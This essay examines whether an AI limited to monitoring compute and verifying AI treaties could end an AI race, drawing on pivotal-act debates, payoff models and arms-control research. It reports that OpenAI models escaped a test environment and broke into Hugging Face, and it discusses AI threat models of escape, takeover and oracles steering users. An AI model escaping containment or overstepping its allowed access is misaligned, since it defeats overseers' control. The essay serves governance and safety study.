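# Whether AI limited to monitoring and treaty verification could stop an AI race

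## What it means for a limited AI task to be decisive

Many researchers believe that companies and governments are racing to build AI systems that could escape human control, and that no single racer can end the race by dropping out. Under one proposal for ending it, an AI system would monitor the computing power that AI development depends on, look for forbidden projects, and report whether the parties to an agreement were keeping it. People would still write the agreement, judge violations and act on them. The question is whether a system that only monitors and reports could stop a race that its makers cannot stop themselves.

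The race continues even though many people in the field fear where it leads. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that hundreds of scientists have endorsed a statement that makes reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The essay also argues that nobody can simply decide to stop, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Once the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, Yudkowsky expects five others to have the same ability within two years, though he offers no calculation for those figures. A developer that holds back therefore gives up money and influence without removing the danger, and one that thinks itself more careful than its rivals has a further reason to stay in front. States can reason the same way about military power. Paul Christiano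 (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, disputes much of Yudkowsky's picture but grants that a decision not to build powerful AI would need coordination between states of a kind that has often failed, even where the stakes were clear and the pressure to defect was much smaller. A promise to stop does little to reassure rivals who cannot check whether it is being kept, and the proposal would give them a way to check.

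### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

How hard such a system is to build safely depends on what sort of system it is. The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into four types. In the summary that *Superintelligence 15* gives for a reading group on the book, an oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own authority to pursue broad and possibly very long-range aims. A tool is a system that was not built to pursue goals.

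*Superintelligence 16*, from the same reading group, quotes a 2012 argument by Holden Karnofsky that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver who is free to ignore it. On this view, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the tool then displays the answer while the agent carries it out. Bostrom doubted that this difference would remain if AI became much more powerful. A strong enough search for solutions can find one that its users never intended, and it may come to include plans for running the search itself, such as acquiring more computers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a related worry about oracles, that a system whose only goal was to reduce its future prediction errors would still have an incentive to make the world more predictable and to steer its users toward questions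 with predictable answers.

An AI inspector examines evidence and reports whether a party kept a rule. It is roughly an oracle that answers a single question, and its answer could be as short as yes, no or undecided, which leaves little room for persuasion. But it would have to run all year without anyone prompting it, so it also resembles what *Superintelligence 15* describes as an autonomous tool, a program that works by itself without steering toward any particular outcome. The example there is an AI that continually reads scientific papers and produces science books. If the inspector reports a hidden data centre, people can go and look. A report that every party is complying is much harder to check, which will matter to anyone who doubts the system's honesty.

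A sovereign would need far more from its designers than the inspector, which needs only enough understanding to tell a forbidden project from a permitted one. If a sovereign had to prevent dangerous AI without consulting anyone, it would have to weigh that aim against privacy, medical research and the rights of people who resisted it, even in situations nobody had foreseen. Its designers would have to supply the values behind those judgments in advance (the literature calls this value loading), and a mistake could be permanent.

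That comparison makes the inspector look slightly safer than it is, because Bostrom's types can overlap in what they do. An oracle that answers a request for step-by-step instructions, for example, does much of what a genie would do. The protection comes from limits on what people may ask the system and what it can send out in reply, not from calling it an oracle.

### Pivotal acts and weak acts

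A system can be perfectly safe but useless. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. A pivotal act, by contrast, is an action that moves the world off a path to AI catastrophe, for instance by preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. Arbital defines the term more broadly, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later.

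Arbital deliberately sets a high bar for calling an event "pivotal". Somebody who wants funding for a paper on driverless trucks can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are harder to keep out of an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but the paper would be one small input among many, and the definition is meant to exclude such cases. Arbital compares the situation to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that improves the odds from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, and curing cancer would not be pivotal either.

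Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies among its borderline cases. The entry gives no reasons, but the classification is awkward for anyone who hopes monitoring will be enough, because the example also includes a world government. Monitoring alone would presumably rank lower.

A weak act is a use of AI that is safe because the AI needs little power or freedom to do it. The hope for AI inspection is that one act could be both weak and pivotal. Yudkowsky, in the MIRI essay, calls this a "pivotal weak use" and sets three conditions for it. The AI must be weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. The act must be strong enough to prevent any other artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) from destroying the world a year later. And people must be unable to perform the act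 now without the AI. Yudkowsky holds that nothing meets all three. The last condition matters for inspection because if people can already do the inspecting themselves, the lack of an AI inspector is not why the race continues.

The design idea behind such hopes is task-directed AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort. It can ask its users when an order is unclear, and it needs only as much power as the order requires. Describing one task safely should also be easier than describing everything that people value. Easier is relative, and the article suggests that the change from a sovereign to a task AI might take the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also brings a standing temptation, because whoever gives the orders can give different ones tomorrow.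 (A network of sensors that looks for secret AI projects could look for other secrets.)

In the discussion attached to the Arbital article, Christiano doubts that the extra safety is worth it, because a system that needs human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision would operate at an enormous disadvantage. The objection seems right for an AI that runs a company or a research programme. It applies much less to an AI inspector, whose whole purpose is to report findings to people and leave the decision to them.

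Arbital's *Minimality principle* applies the same idea to choosing between plans. The first sufficiently advanced AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would still prevent the next ones from destroying the world. Danger here depends on the kind of thinking the plan requires of the AI, so a plan that seems alarming for other reasons can still qualify. Most security officials would be alarmed by sensors inside a rival's most secret data centres, but reading those sensors might take only narrow pattern-matching. Asking an AI for a strategy to bring about world peace sounds harmless, but could require open-ended reasoning about every government on Earth.

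However, it is difficult to limit a general system to the level of ability its task needs. As Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out, a general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so engineers cannot set the two at different strengths. Whether inspection counts as a weak act therefore depends on whether a fairly specialised system can do it. If catching a determined cheat takes an AI that can reason about chip design, false accounts and deception at least as well as the cheat, much of the safety of using a limited system is lost.

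Some people reject the search for pivotal acts. Christiano calls the idea misguided because aligned AI could greatly reduce the danger through many contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risk convincingly, none of which would be pivotal on its own. An objection in *Pivotal acts means something specific* is that the term artificially divides a continuous range of actions and nudges people toward heroic ones. *Pivotal act intentions* argues against plans in which one group uses AGI to shut down every other project by hacking, sabotage, media campaigns or threats.

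That last complaint largely doesn't apply to an AI inspector that serves a treaty, since the parties would have agreed to it. Christiano also argues that many proposed pivotal acts involve winning overwhelming power and then using it to impose a modest policy, such as restrictions on powerful computers. Inspection would support the same policy with the parties' consent, but that consent is hard to get, and Christiano admits that success by ordinary political means would be historically unusual.

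### Sufficient alone, or decisive given the rest

Supporters of an AI inspector need its contribution to be decisive. A contribution is decisive if it turns failure into success when everything else stays the same, even if it would not be enough alone.

Whether a limited AI task is decisive depends on what else is in place, as it does with a smoke alarm. An alarm can't put out a fire, but in a town with a good fire brigade, where fires usually go unnoticed until they have spread, it can keep a kitchen fire from destroying the house. If the town has no brigade, the family gets out but the house still burns down. If a watchman already spots every fire within a minute, the alarm saves nothing.

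Several things can be decisive at once. If a house survives a fire only because it has both a working alarm and a good fire brigade, each is decisive given the other, and it makes no sense to ask which one really saved the house. Calling a task decisive therefore claims less than it seems to, and Arbital's warning about inputs to a large pool still applies. That warning is meant to catch claims like "better monitoring would help." A serious case for inspection has to show that the other inputs are in place, or would be once inspection existed, and that nothing easier could take inspection's place.

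### From a rule to a result

Suppose states agree that nobody may train an AI model with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For this simple rule to prevent anything, seven conditions must hold.

| Link | What has to happen | Who does it under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | States settle the limit, the exceptions and what counts as one training run | People |
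| Observe | Sensors, chip records and power readings show what computers are doing | AI, using equipment that people install |
| Detect | The inspector picks out a forbidden run among all the permitted work | AI |
| Attribute | The evidence ties the run to a particular company or state | AI proposes, people confirm |
| Report | The finding reaches the parties in a form they can believe | AI |
| Decide | The parties judge whether it is a violation and choose a response | People |
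| Enforce | Law, sanctions, sabotage or force make the violator stop or pay | People |

The AI handles the middle steps of the process, and people handle the first and last. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping a particular rule.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ends of the chain matter. Suppose the seven links are independent, and each holds 90% of the time except detection, which holds only 10% of the time. The chain then works about 5% of the time (0.9⁶ × 0.1). If detection improves to 90%, the chain works 48% of the time. Now suppose enforcement also holds only 10% of the time, because no state is willing to confront a powerful violator. The same improvement in detection then raises the chain's success rate from 0.6% to about 5%. The inspector is equally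 good in both cases but is nowhere near decisive in the second.

The assumption of independence is certainly wrong. A government that expects inspectors to catch it may never cheat, which leaves the enforcers with little to do, and one that expects no punishment may not bother to hide. Most of the disagreement about the proposal is about which links are weak and whether AI can strengthen them safely. One position is that verification is what's missing, and that rivals would accept and enforce a halt if each could see that the others were keeping to it. Yudkowsky's position is that no safe, limited task is enough, because an AI able to end the race would be powerful enough to be dangerous itself. It is also possible that human inspectors could already do the job with existing instruments, and that governments are unwilling to let them in.

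## The case that verification is the missing piece

The case for verification rests on its supporters' belief that the rivals would all rather stop together, and keep racing only because none of them can check the others. If that is true, nobody needs to force them to stop. An AI inspector they all trusted would be decisive, because it would make possible an agreement that every side already prefers.

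### The race with and without an inspector

The table gives invented payoffs for one of two sides choosing between restraint and racing. The other side faces the same choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 4 | 1 |

Without a way to see what the rival is doing, racing is the better choice in both columns. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races too. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

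Now suppose an inspector catches a secret project with probability p, and the race resumes if the project is caught. A side that cheats gets 4 if the inspector misses the project and 1 if the inspector catches it, which averages 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Restraint yields 3, so it is better than cheating once p exceeds one third.

That is a low bar. The inspector can miss more than half of all secret projects and still make cheating a bad bet. Nobody has to punish the cheat either, beyond ending their own restraint. The honest side will want to do that anyway, because racing pays it 1 and waiting pays 0, so the threat is easy to believe. (The example leaves out false alarms, and it assumes that the discovery comes early enough for the honest side to catch up.)

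A better inspector also reduces how much the sides have to trust each other. In this example, restraint is the better choice if the probability that the rival will comply is above (1 − p)/2p. When p is just over one third, a side has to be almost certain that its rival will comply. The required probability falls to 50% when p is one half and to about 6% when p is 0.9. A government with a very good inspector could keep to the deal even if it expected its rival to cheat, because it would probably find out. But unless the inspector is perfect, two sides that are each convinced the other will race will both race, so someone still has to bring them to mutual restraint before inspection can keep it stable.

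*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) develops a fuller version of the example for a pause between two leading AI powers. The payoffs come in the same order: 3.2 for a secret advance the rival doesn't answer, 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. A detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter cheating, close to the simple example's one third. The model also includes a monitoring cost, which both countries pay in advance, and lets either country refuse the deal. At the start of the pause, cooperation is worth about 1.64 to each country after that cost, and both gain by signing without coercion. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would refuse from the outset. Low cost could therefore matter as much as accuracy in inspection, which is a point in favour of using AI for it.

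Deterring a cheat is different from stopping one. At Gan's threshold, a country that tried a secret advance anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that worries about a reckless or badly informed rival would want a much better inspector than the minimum. Gan is also open about having no evidence for the values that countries place on survival and on strategic control, so the figure of 32% is an illustration. (The time left to respond to a secret advance also shrinks during the pause, as computing power grows.)

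The threshold depends heavily on what the sides think is at stake. In general, p has to exceed the extra gain from cheating successfully, divided by the gap between successful cheating and an open race. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner could dominate the other side permanently, the inspector would have to catch 78% of cheats. If a mutual race were worth 2 instead of 1, because leaders thought AI less dangerous, it would have to catch half. So the more leaders fear a race, the smaller the share of cheats the inspector needs to catch. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models an agreement between two blocs, similarly concludes that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the probability of catastrophe, because a defector gives up more safety.

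The argument fails if leaders don't value mutual restraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and a state that pauses alone loses security. If that multiple is one, two equal rivals score zero whether they both race or both stop. The only benefit of stopping together is then the danger they avoid, and the formula leaves that danger out. The paper also treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a future one. A government that shares this view might give the future risk almost no weight, and then the 3 in the table would shrink towards 1. Even perfect verification couldn't help in that case, because neither state would gain from an agreement.

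### Evidence that the racers want the option to slow down

Some employees of the leading AI companies have described their position in much the same terms. On 28 July 2026, they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The list of signers that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening, in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Within days the total reached 1,324, the figure Simon Willison gives on his weblog. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

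*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the full statement. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need a way to gain time, but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

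The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause but do want the option of one, with third-party support when the time comes (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Experts told Nolan that, for the reason the payoff table would suggest, the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and bind everyone to the same rules at once.

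OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

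This is decent evidence that many people inside the race would prefer a joint slowdown to an uncontrolled race, at least under some conditions. It is weaker evidence that verification is what they lack. The statement never mentions verification, and "governance tools" could also mean a treaty, a regulator or a way to punish violators. Some signers were more specific. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, called for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Others disagree about what the tools would be for. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, thinks that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive, while Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the statement played down the danger, and asked how stronger oversight would solve the problem.

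Signing also took little commitment, because a company that endorses research into future tools gives up nothing today. By one count that thezvi quotes, about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, though senior people were much more likely to. More important for a treaty, the signers are employees, and the four companies with the most signers are American. The statement doesn't show that the US or Chinese government would accept limits if it could check the other's compliance. Some people also dispute that the tools are missing, because they think human inspectors could already do the job.

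### Why inspection is hard to accept

Arms control is rare, even though states have long known how to inspect each other's weapons, which suggests that being able to check isn't enough. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of the world's output, mostly without any agreed limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this rarity, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side in to inspect.

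Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are dangerous for the side being inspected. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned missiles also learn how the base is laid out, what else it holds and how best to attack it. Any agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement (the security requirement). If reassuring one side takes more inspection than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both would gain from one.

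The payoff example shows the same thing if inspection exposes secrets worth s to each side. Restraint under inspection is then worth 3 − s, compared with 1 for racing, so a side will sign only if s is less than 2. If full access for foreign inspectors exposes secrets worth 2.5 to each side, both will refuse, however good the inspectors are. Agreement is even harder in Coe and Vaynman's version, because the secrets one side loses also give the other a reason to attack or build up its forces.

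Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein's government kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They conclude that it had nothing to hide but feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers limited only large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying. In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections only where the risk seemed fairly mild.

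Together, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose three settings, found that the trade-off had blocked agreements in each, and inferred that it is common. That inference seems fair, although a historian could give more weight to other causes in any of the three, such as Iraq's plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

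AI looks like a hard case by their standards. Inspection has to be more intrusive when a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one, and intrusive inspection is dangerous when other secrets are kept nearby. The same chips can train a forbidden model, run a customer service program or analyse satellite photographs for an army. A satellite can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not what it is computing. To find out, an inspector would have to look at the work itself, which may include a company's most valuable models and a government's intelligence files.

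### An inspector that discloses almost nothing

With human inspectors, checking compliance conflicts with protecting secrets. An inspector who reads a rival's code to check one rule can also learn how the code works, and can't be instructed to forget it afterwards. The inspector may also be a spy.

Software could be different, because an AI inspector could read all the code, data and records in a data centre while running inside a sealed system that lets out only a one-word verdict. The operators could then erase the inspector's copy of everything it had read. Since neither government would receive the underlying material, greater access would improve detection without giving the inspecting side much of an advantage. The argument depends on this limit, though how engineers would enforce it is a separate question. In the payoff example, the limit could reduce s from 2.5 to perhaps 0.2, and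 the payoff from restraint would then be 2.8.

Coe and Vaynman's mathematics strongly supports the argument that an AI system with no power to act could change history. They prove that if inspection doesn't affect how the sides would fare in a conflict, an agreement is always possible, even when cheating is very tempting and inspection is imperfect. If inspection is good enough, a state that arms slowly is no worse off with an agreement than without one, even against a rival that can arm quickly. An AI inspector that could detect cheating without disclosing other secrets would remove what they regard as the main obstacle to arms control.

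The proof depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, monitoring costs nothing and never produces a false alarm, and both sides know at once if a state has succeeded in arming. Each side must also believe the inspector, which is a strong assumption when the inspector is software that one side may suspect the other of having altered.

Inspection would also still reveal some information. The parties have to know where the computers are to install an inspector, and Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that armed forces may refuse to reveal the location of chips they depend on. They suggest monitoring hardware closely while hiding its location. A verdict can also reveal information, since "undecided" from a particular site invites questions about that site. These leaks look much smaller than those from a team of foreign experts reading the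 code, but a general deciding whether to sign will still see them as a risk.

### Whether anyone could build it

Two long reports from July 2025 examine whether states could verify compliance with rules about AI in practice. Harack and colleagues, a group of more than twenty authors centred on the University of Oxford, deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

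Whether states can verify an AI agreement depends on its type, according to Harack and colleagues. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. A halt to dangerous AI development would require verifying rules about what data centres compute, which states cannot yet do, but Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after that effort.

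One way to check data centres would be to install small, purpose-built devices that record network traffic in a form that reveals nothing by itself. The parties would then test the underlying data in a neutral data centre that they had jointly built and inspected. Harack and colleagues think states might design and install these devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new security features inside chips would take several years to spread. They add that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive the network scheme would be at full scale.

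Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. In their account, a verifier has to confirm both that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is and that the state has no large undeclared projects. The second task is harder in principle, because an inspector can visit a declared data centre but can't directly observe that no others exist. For both tasks they propose six kinds of evidence, which they call layers.

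| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Functions built into the AI chips | Parties may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical readings | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
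| Interviews | Questions put to staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Others cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. Six independent layers that each had only a 7% chance of detecting a secret project would together have about a 35% chance (1 − 0.93⁶), just over the one third in the payoff example. But a capable state would try to defeat several layers at once, for example by putting a secret project at a remote site with a small, loyal staff, so the real chance would probably be lower.

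They found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state could evade the three technical layers until research and construction have made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their results would be less certain. They also warn that verification could do harm by exposing sensitive information or concentrating power, and they want any enforcement that the equipment makes possible to require approval from several parties.

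Both reports mostly describe chips, seals, cryptography and staff, and neither centres its plan on a powerful AI. Ordinary programs could do many of the checks. Harack and colleagues leave open whether automated checks would be enough, or whether people would have to look at the unclear cases. Those cases probably offer the best argument that an AI inspector could be decisive. If a case is too complicated for a simple program and the material is too secret to show a foreign expert, a system that could judge the material and then forget it would fill a gap. It is hard to say how often such cases would arise.

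Both teams also depend on governments that are willing to act. Harack and colleagues write that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without the political will to build the equipment, and that states will need enforcement as well as verification. This is a problem for the view that verification is the missing piece, because governments that won't restrain themselves until they can check their rivals must first spend years making checks possible and let outsiders into their data centres. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 each led fairly quickly to cooperation between states, and a serious AI incident might do the same. Governments can change their minds within weeks of a crisis, but they can't produce and install the hardware that quickly, which is a good reason to start on the tools before anyone has agreed to slow down.

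## The case that no safe, limited task is enough

Supporters of inspection believe the racers would rather stop together, but Yudkowsky assumes that anyone trying to end the race faces rivals who are about as capable and do not want it to end. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that no modest use of AI can succeed against such rivals.

People often ask Yudkowsky why AI can't be limited to some job that seems safe. He nearly always answers either that the job requires thinking too powerful to be safe, or that an AI limited to that job won't prevent a less careful rival from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of such a rival is Facebook AI Research.

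His three demands on a weak act are that it be safe because the AI is weak, that it be strong enough to stop every other dangerous AI, and that it be impossible today without AI. Each demand is easy to meet separately, but they conflict. An AI powerful enough to stop everyone is also powerful enough to do terrible harm, while people could often already do the jobs that need little power.

### Inspection against the three demands

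The table compares an AI that only reports violations with one that also stops them.

| Demand | Watches and reports | Watches and shuts violators down |
|---|---|---|
| Safe because it is weak | Probably, if a fairly narrow system can do the work | No |
| Strong enough to stop every other dangerous AI | Not by itself | Perhaps |
| Impossible today without AI | Disputed | Probably |

Safety is the reporting system's strongest point. Yudkowsky warns that a sufficiently capable AI could overpower humanity through any channel of moderate bandwidth, such as an internet connection that lets it order materials and hire people. An AI inspector's channel could be much narrower. One verdict a day, chosen from "yes", "no" and "undecided", comes to about 580 bits a year, roughly as much information as 72 typed characters.

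An inspector whose outputs are restricted may still be a powerful system, however. Yudkowsky argues that the best methods for solving one problem carry over to others, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that can recognise a disguised training run probably also has a good deal of the knowledge needed to disguise one. If finding the best-hidden projects takes a very capable general system, its safety will depend on how well it is contained. Yudkowsky compares such systems to a nuclear core that melts down when its safeguards fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Those models were nowhere near able to end the AI race, which suggests that general systems can become unsafe long before they are capable enough to end it.

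In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects AI to become much more useful than Yudkowsky thinks it will before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. If so, there may be a period when AI can do difficult inspection work safely. However, Christiano states most of his disagreements without arguing for them. A system that is useful for research can also still miss a well-hidden data centre.

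An AI limited to inspection seems too weak to stop a race. Even if it did its job perfectly and found a secret project, the race would continue if the government behind the project carried on. Giving the AI the power to shut violators down would solve this problem, but it would then have to break into or disable computers in any country, against their owners' resistance, and a system that could do that would not be weak.

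Yudkowsky also thinks that restraint by every powerful actor would only buy time, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely across the world. Suppose a dangerous AI takes a thousand times more computing than a treaty allows, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. After about ten years, a developer could build the AI within the limit, and the inspector would correctly report that everyone was complying. To prevent this, a treaty would have to tighten its limit or also restrict research. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement on superintelligence includes both chip monitoring and measures to verify restrictions on research.

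An act passes Yudkowsky's own test if it would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, so a treaty that held for only a decade would still pass.

Whether people could do the job without AI is less clear. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras, none of which takes advanced AI. But even when the means exist, verification can be impossible because governments won't allow anyone to use them. Harack and colleagues note that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. An AI inspector might therefore make a treaty possible if governments would accept it but refuse equally skilled foreign experts.

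### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a strong enough act is to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips that developers use to train most advanced AI. He imagines an AI that designs molecule-sized machines and releases them to find and destroy every GPU in the world.

Yudkowsky does not advocate doing this. He chose the example as a mild overestimate of the power needed to prevent anyone else from destroying the world within the next few months or years. He also uses it to test proposals for making AI safe, by asking whether the method could be used on a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He thinks many clever proposals fail this test because either the resulting system couldn't do the task, or a system that could would be too hard to align.

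Burning all GPUs is difficult partly because the machines doing it would have to work in the open world, among chips in homes, universities and military bases. They would also have to succeed the first time. An AI can learn chess by losing millions of games, but its developers can't give it a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice.

The example understates what is needed in one respect. Factories could make new GPUs, so someone would have to keep looking for new chips and stopping production. Even the most violent way of ending the race would need monitoring to have a lasting effect.

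The force needed for the rest of the job depends on who resists. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the companies and factories that make AI chips are all in those two countries or in states that depend closely on them. The two governments could order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both could send auditors. The project estimates that customer records and the size of data centres would let the governments trace 98.5% of existing chips.

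A government can shut down the chips in its own data centres without molecular machines, by ordering the operators to turn them off and sending the police if they refuse. Extraordinary force might still be necessary against a hostile state outside the agreement, and the untraced 1.5% could matter a great deal. If the world had 20 million AI chips, an invented figure, 300,000 would be untraced. But to "burn all GPUs", one group would need enough power to act against nearly everyone else, which is much more than two superpowers would need to close data centres on their own territory.

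### Critch's distributed process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes and endorses Yudkowsky's passage denying that weak acts exist, but he draws a different lesson from it. Critch thinks many actors should share the work of changing the world's course, because one actor would need dangerous power to do it alone.

Two months earlier, in *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch had criticised an argument he had heard from dozens of people. According to this argument, AGI could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he would speak of what "the world allows" instead of what the group allows, which leaves room for someone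 else to stop the other projects. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who did not believe the danger was real. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology.

Critch also argues that planning to attack rivals does harm well before any attack. The plan frightens rivals, who race harder and take more risks. The company making the plan has to recruit people who are willing to sabotage other firms, and those people may come to distrust each other. Once they have a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

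Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy computer hardware by force in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies preparing to do it.

The later post separates a pivotal outcome, meaning a world on a safer path, from the way the world gets there. Critch's example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. One institution that imposed this system on everyone would be carrying out a pivotal act. If several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in their own jurisdictions, they would reach the same outcome through what Critch calls a pivotal process.

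Critch thinks the process is safer because it can happen piece by piece, and easier because no single group would seem about to change the whole world by force. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, and he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough.

### Who would run the immune system

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AI systems would have to rewrite the world's software to achieve it. He also asked how the "world global dictatorship" operating the pulse emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He asked whether drones would kill leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. Yudkowsky said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, since any plan sounds gentler when its author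 leaves out the details.

This is a good reply to the immune system, because dividing the work among ten governments doesn't change what the emitters would do to an eleventh that didn't want to take part. But it barely weakens Critch's point about fear. Rivals could reasonably be less afraid of an agreement they had helped to write than of a company that planned to destroy their computers.

Another exchange in the same comments is more useful for judging an AI inspector. A commenter who has worked on hardware and software systems proposed protecting the network from attack with separate computers that would examine internet traffic and send alerts in a fixed format to a central machine. People would review each alert before anything happened. The commenter noted that the harm from a false alarm would depend on the action that followed, which might be a missile strike. Another commenter replied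 that an imprecise detector would either shut down innocent computers or let rogue AI through, while a precise one would need constant updates to keep up with new AI, and every update would give attackers another way in. An inspector would face the same problem, but a mistaken report that people can check is much less dangerous than a mistaken strike.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI worried more generally about shared processes, because every extra step or participant can fail and a complicated plan makes it harder to see which part is supposed to save the world. He estimated that if something does save the future, there is roughly a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. A commenter on the other side gave about the same odds to deliberately planned pivotal acts. Neither showed a calculation, so the figures mostly reflect each one's low opinion of the other's approach.

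Others doubted that anyone could bring such a process about. One reader of *Pivotal act intentions* objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Yudkowsky told Critch to start by getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. That ought to be far easier than controlling AI, because people already understand plagues and much less money is at stake. The comparison is a fair reason to doubt that governments will act, though states that see AI as a threat to their own power might move faster.

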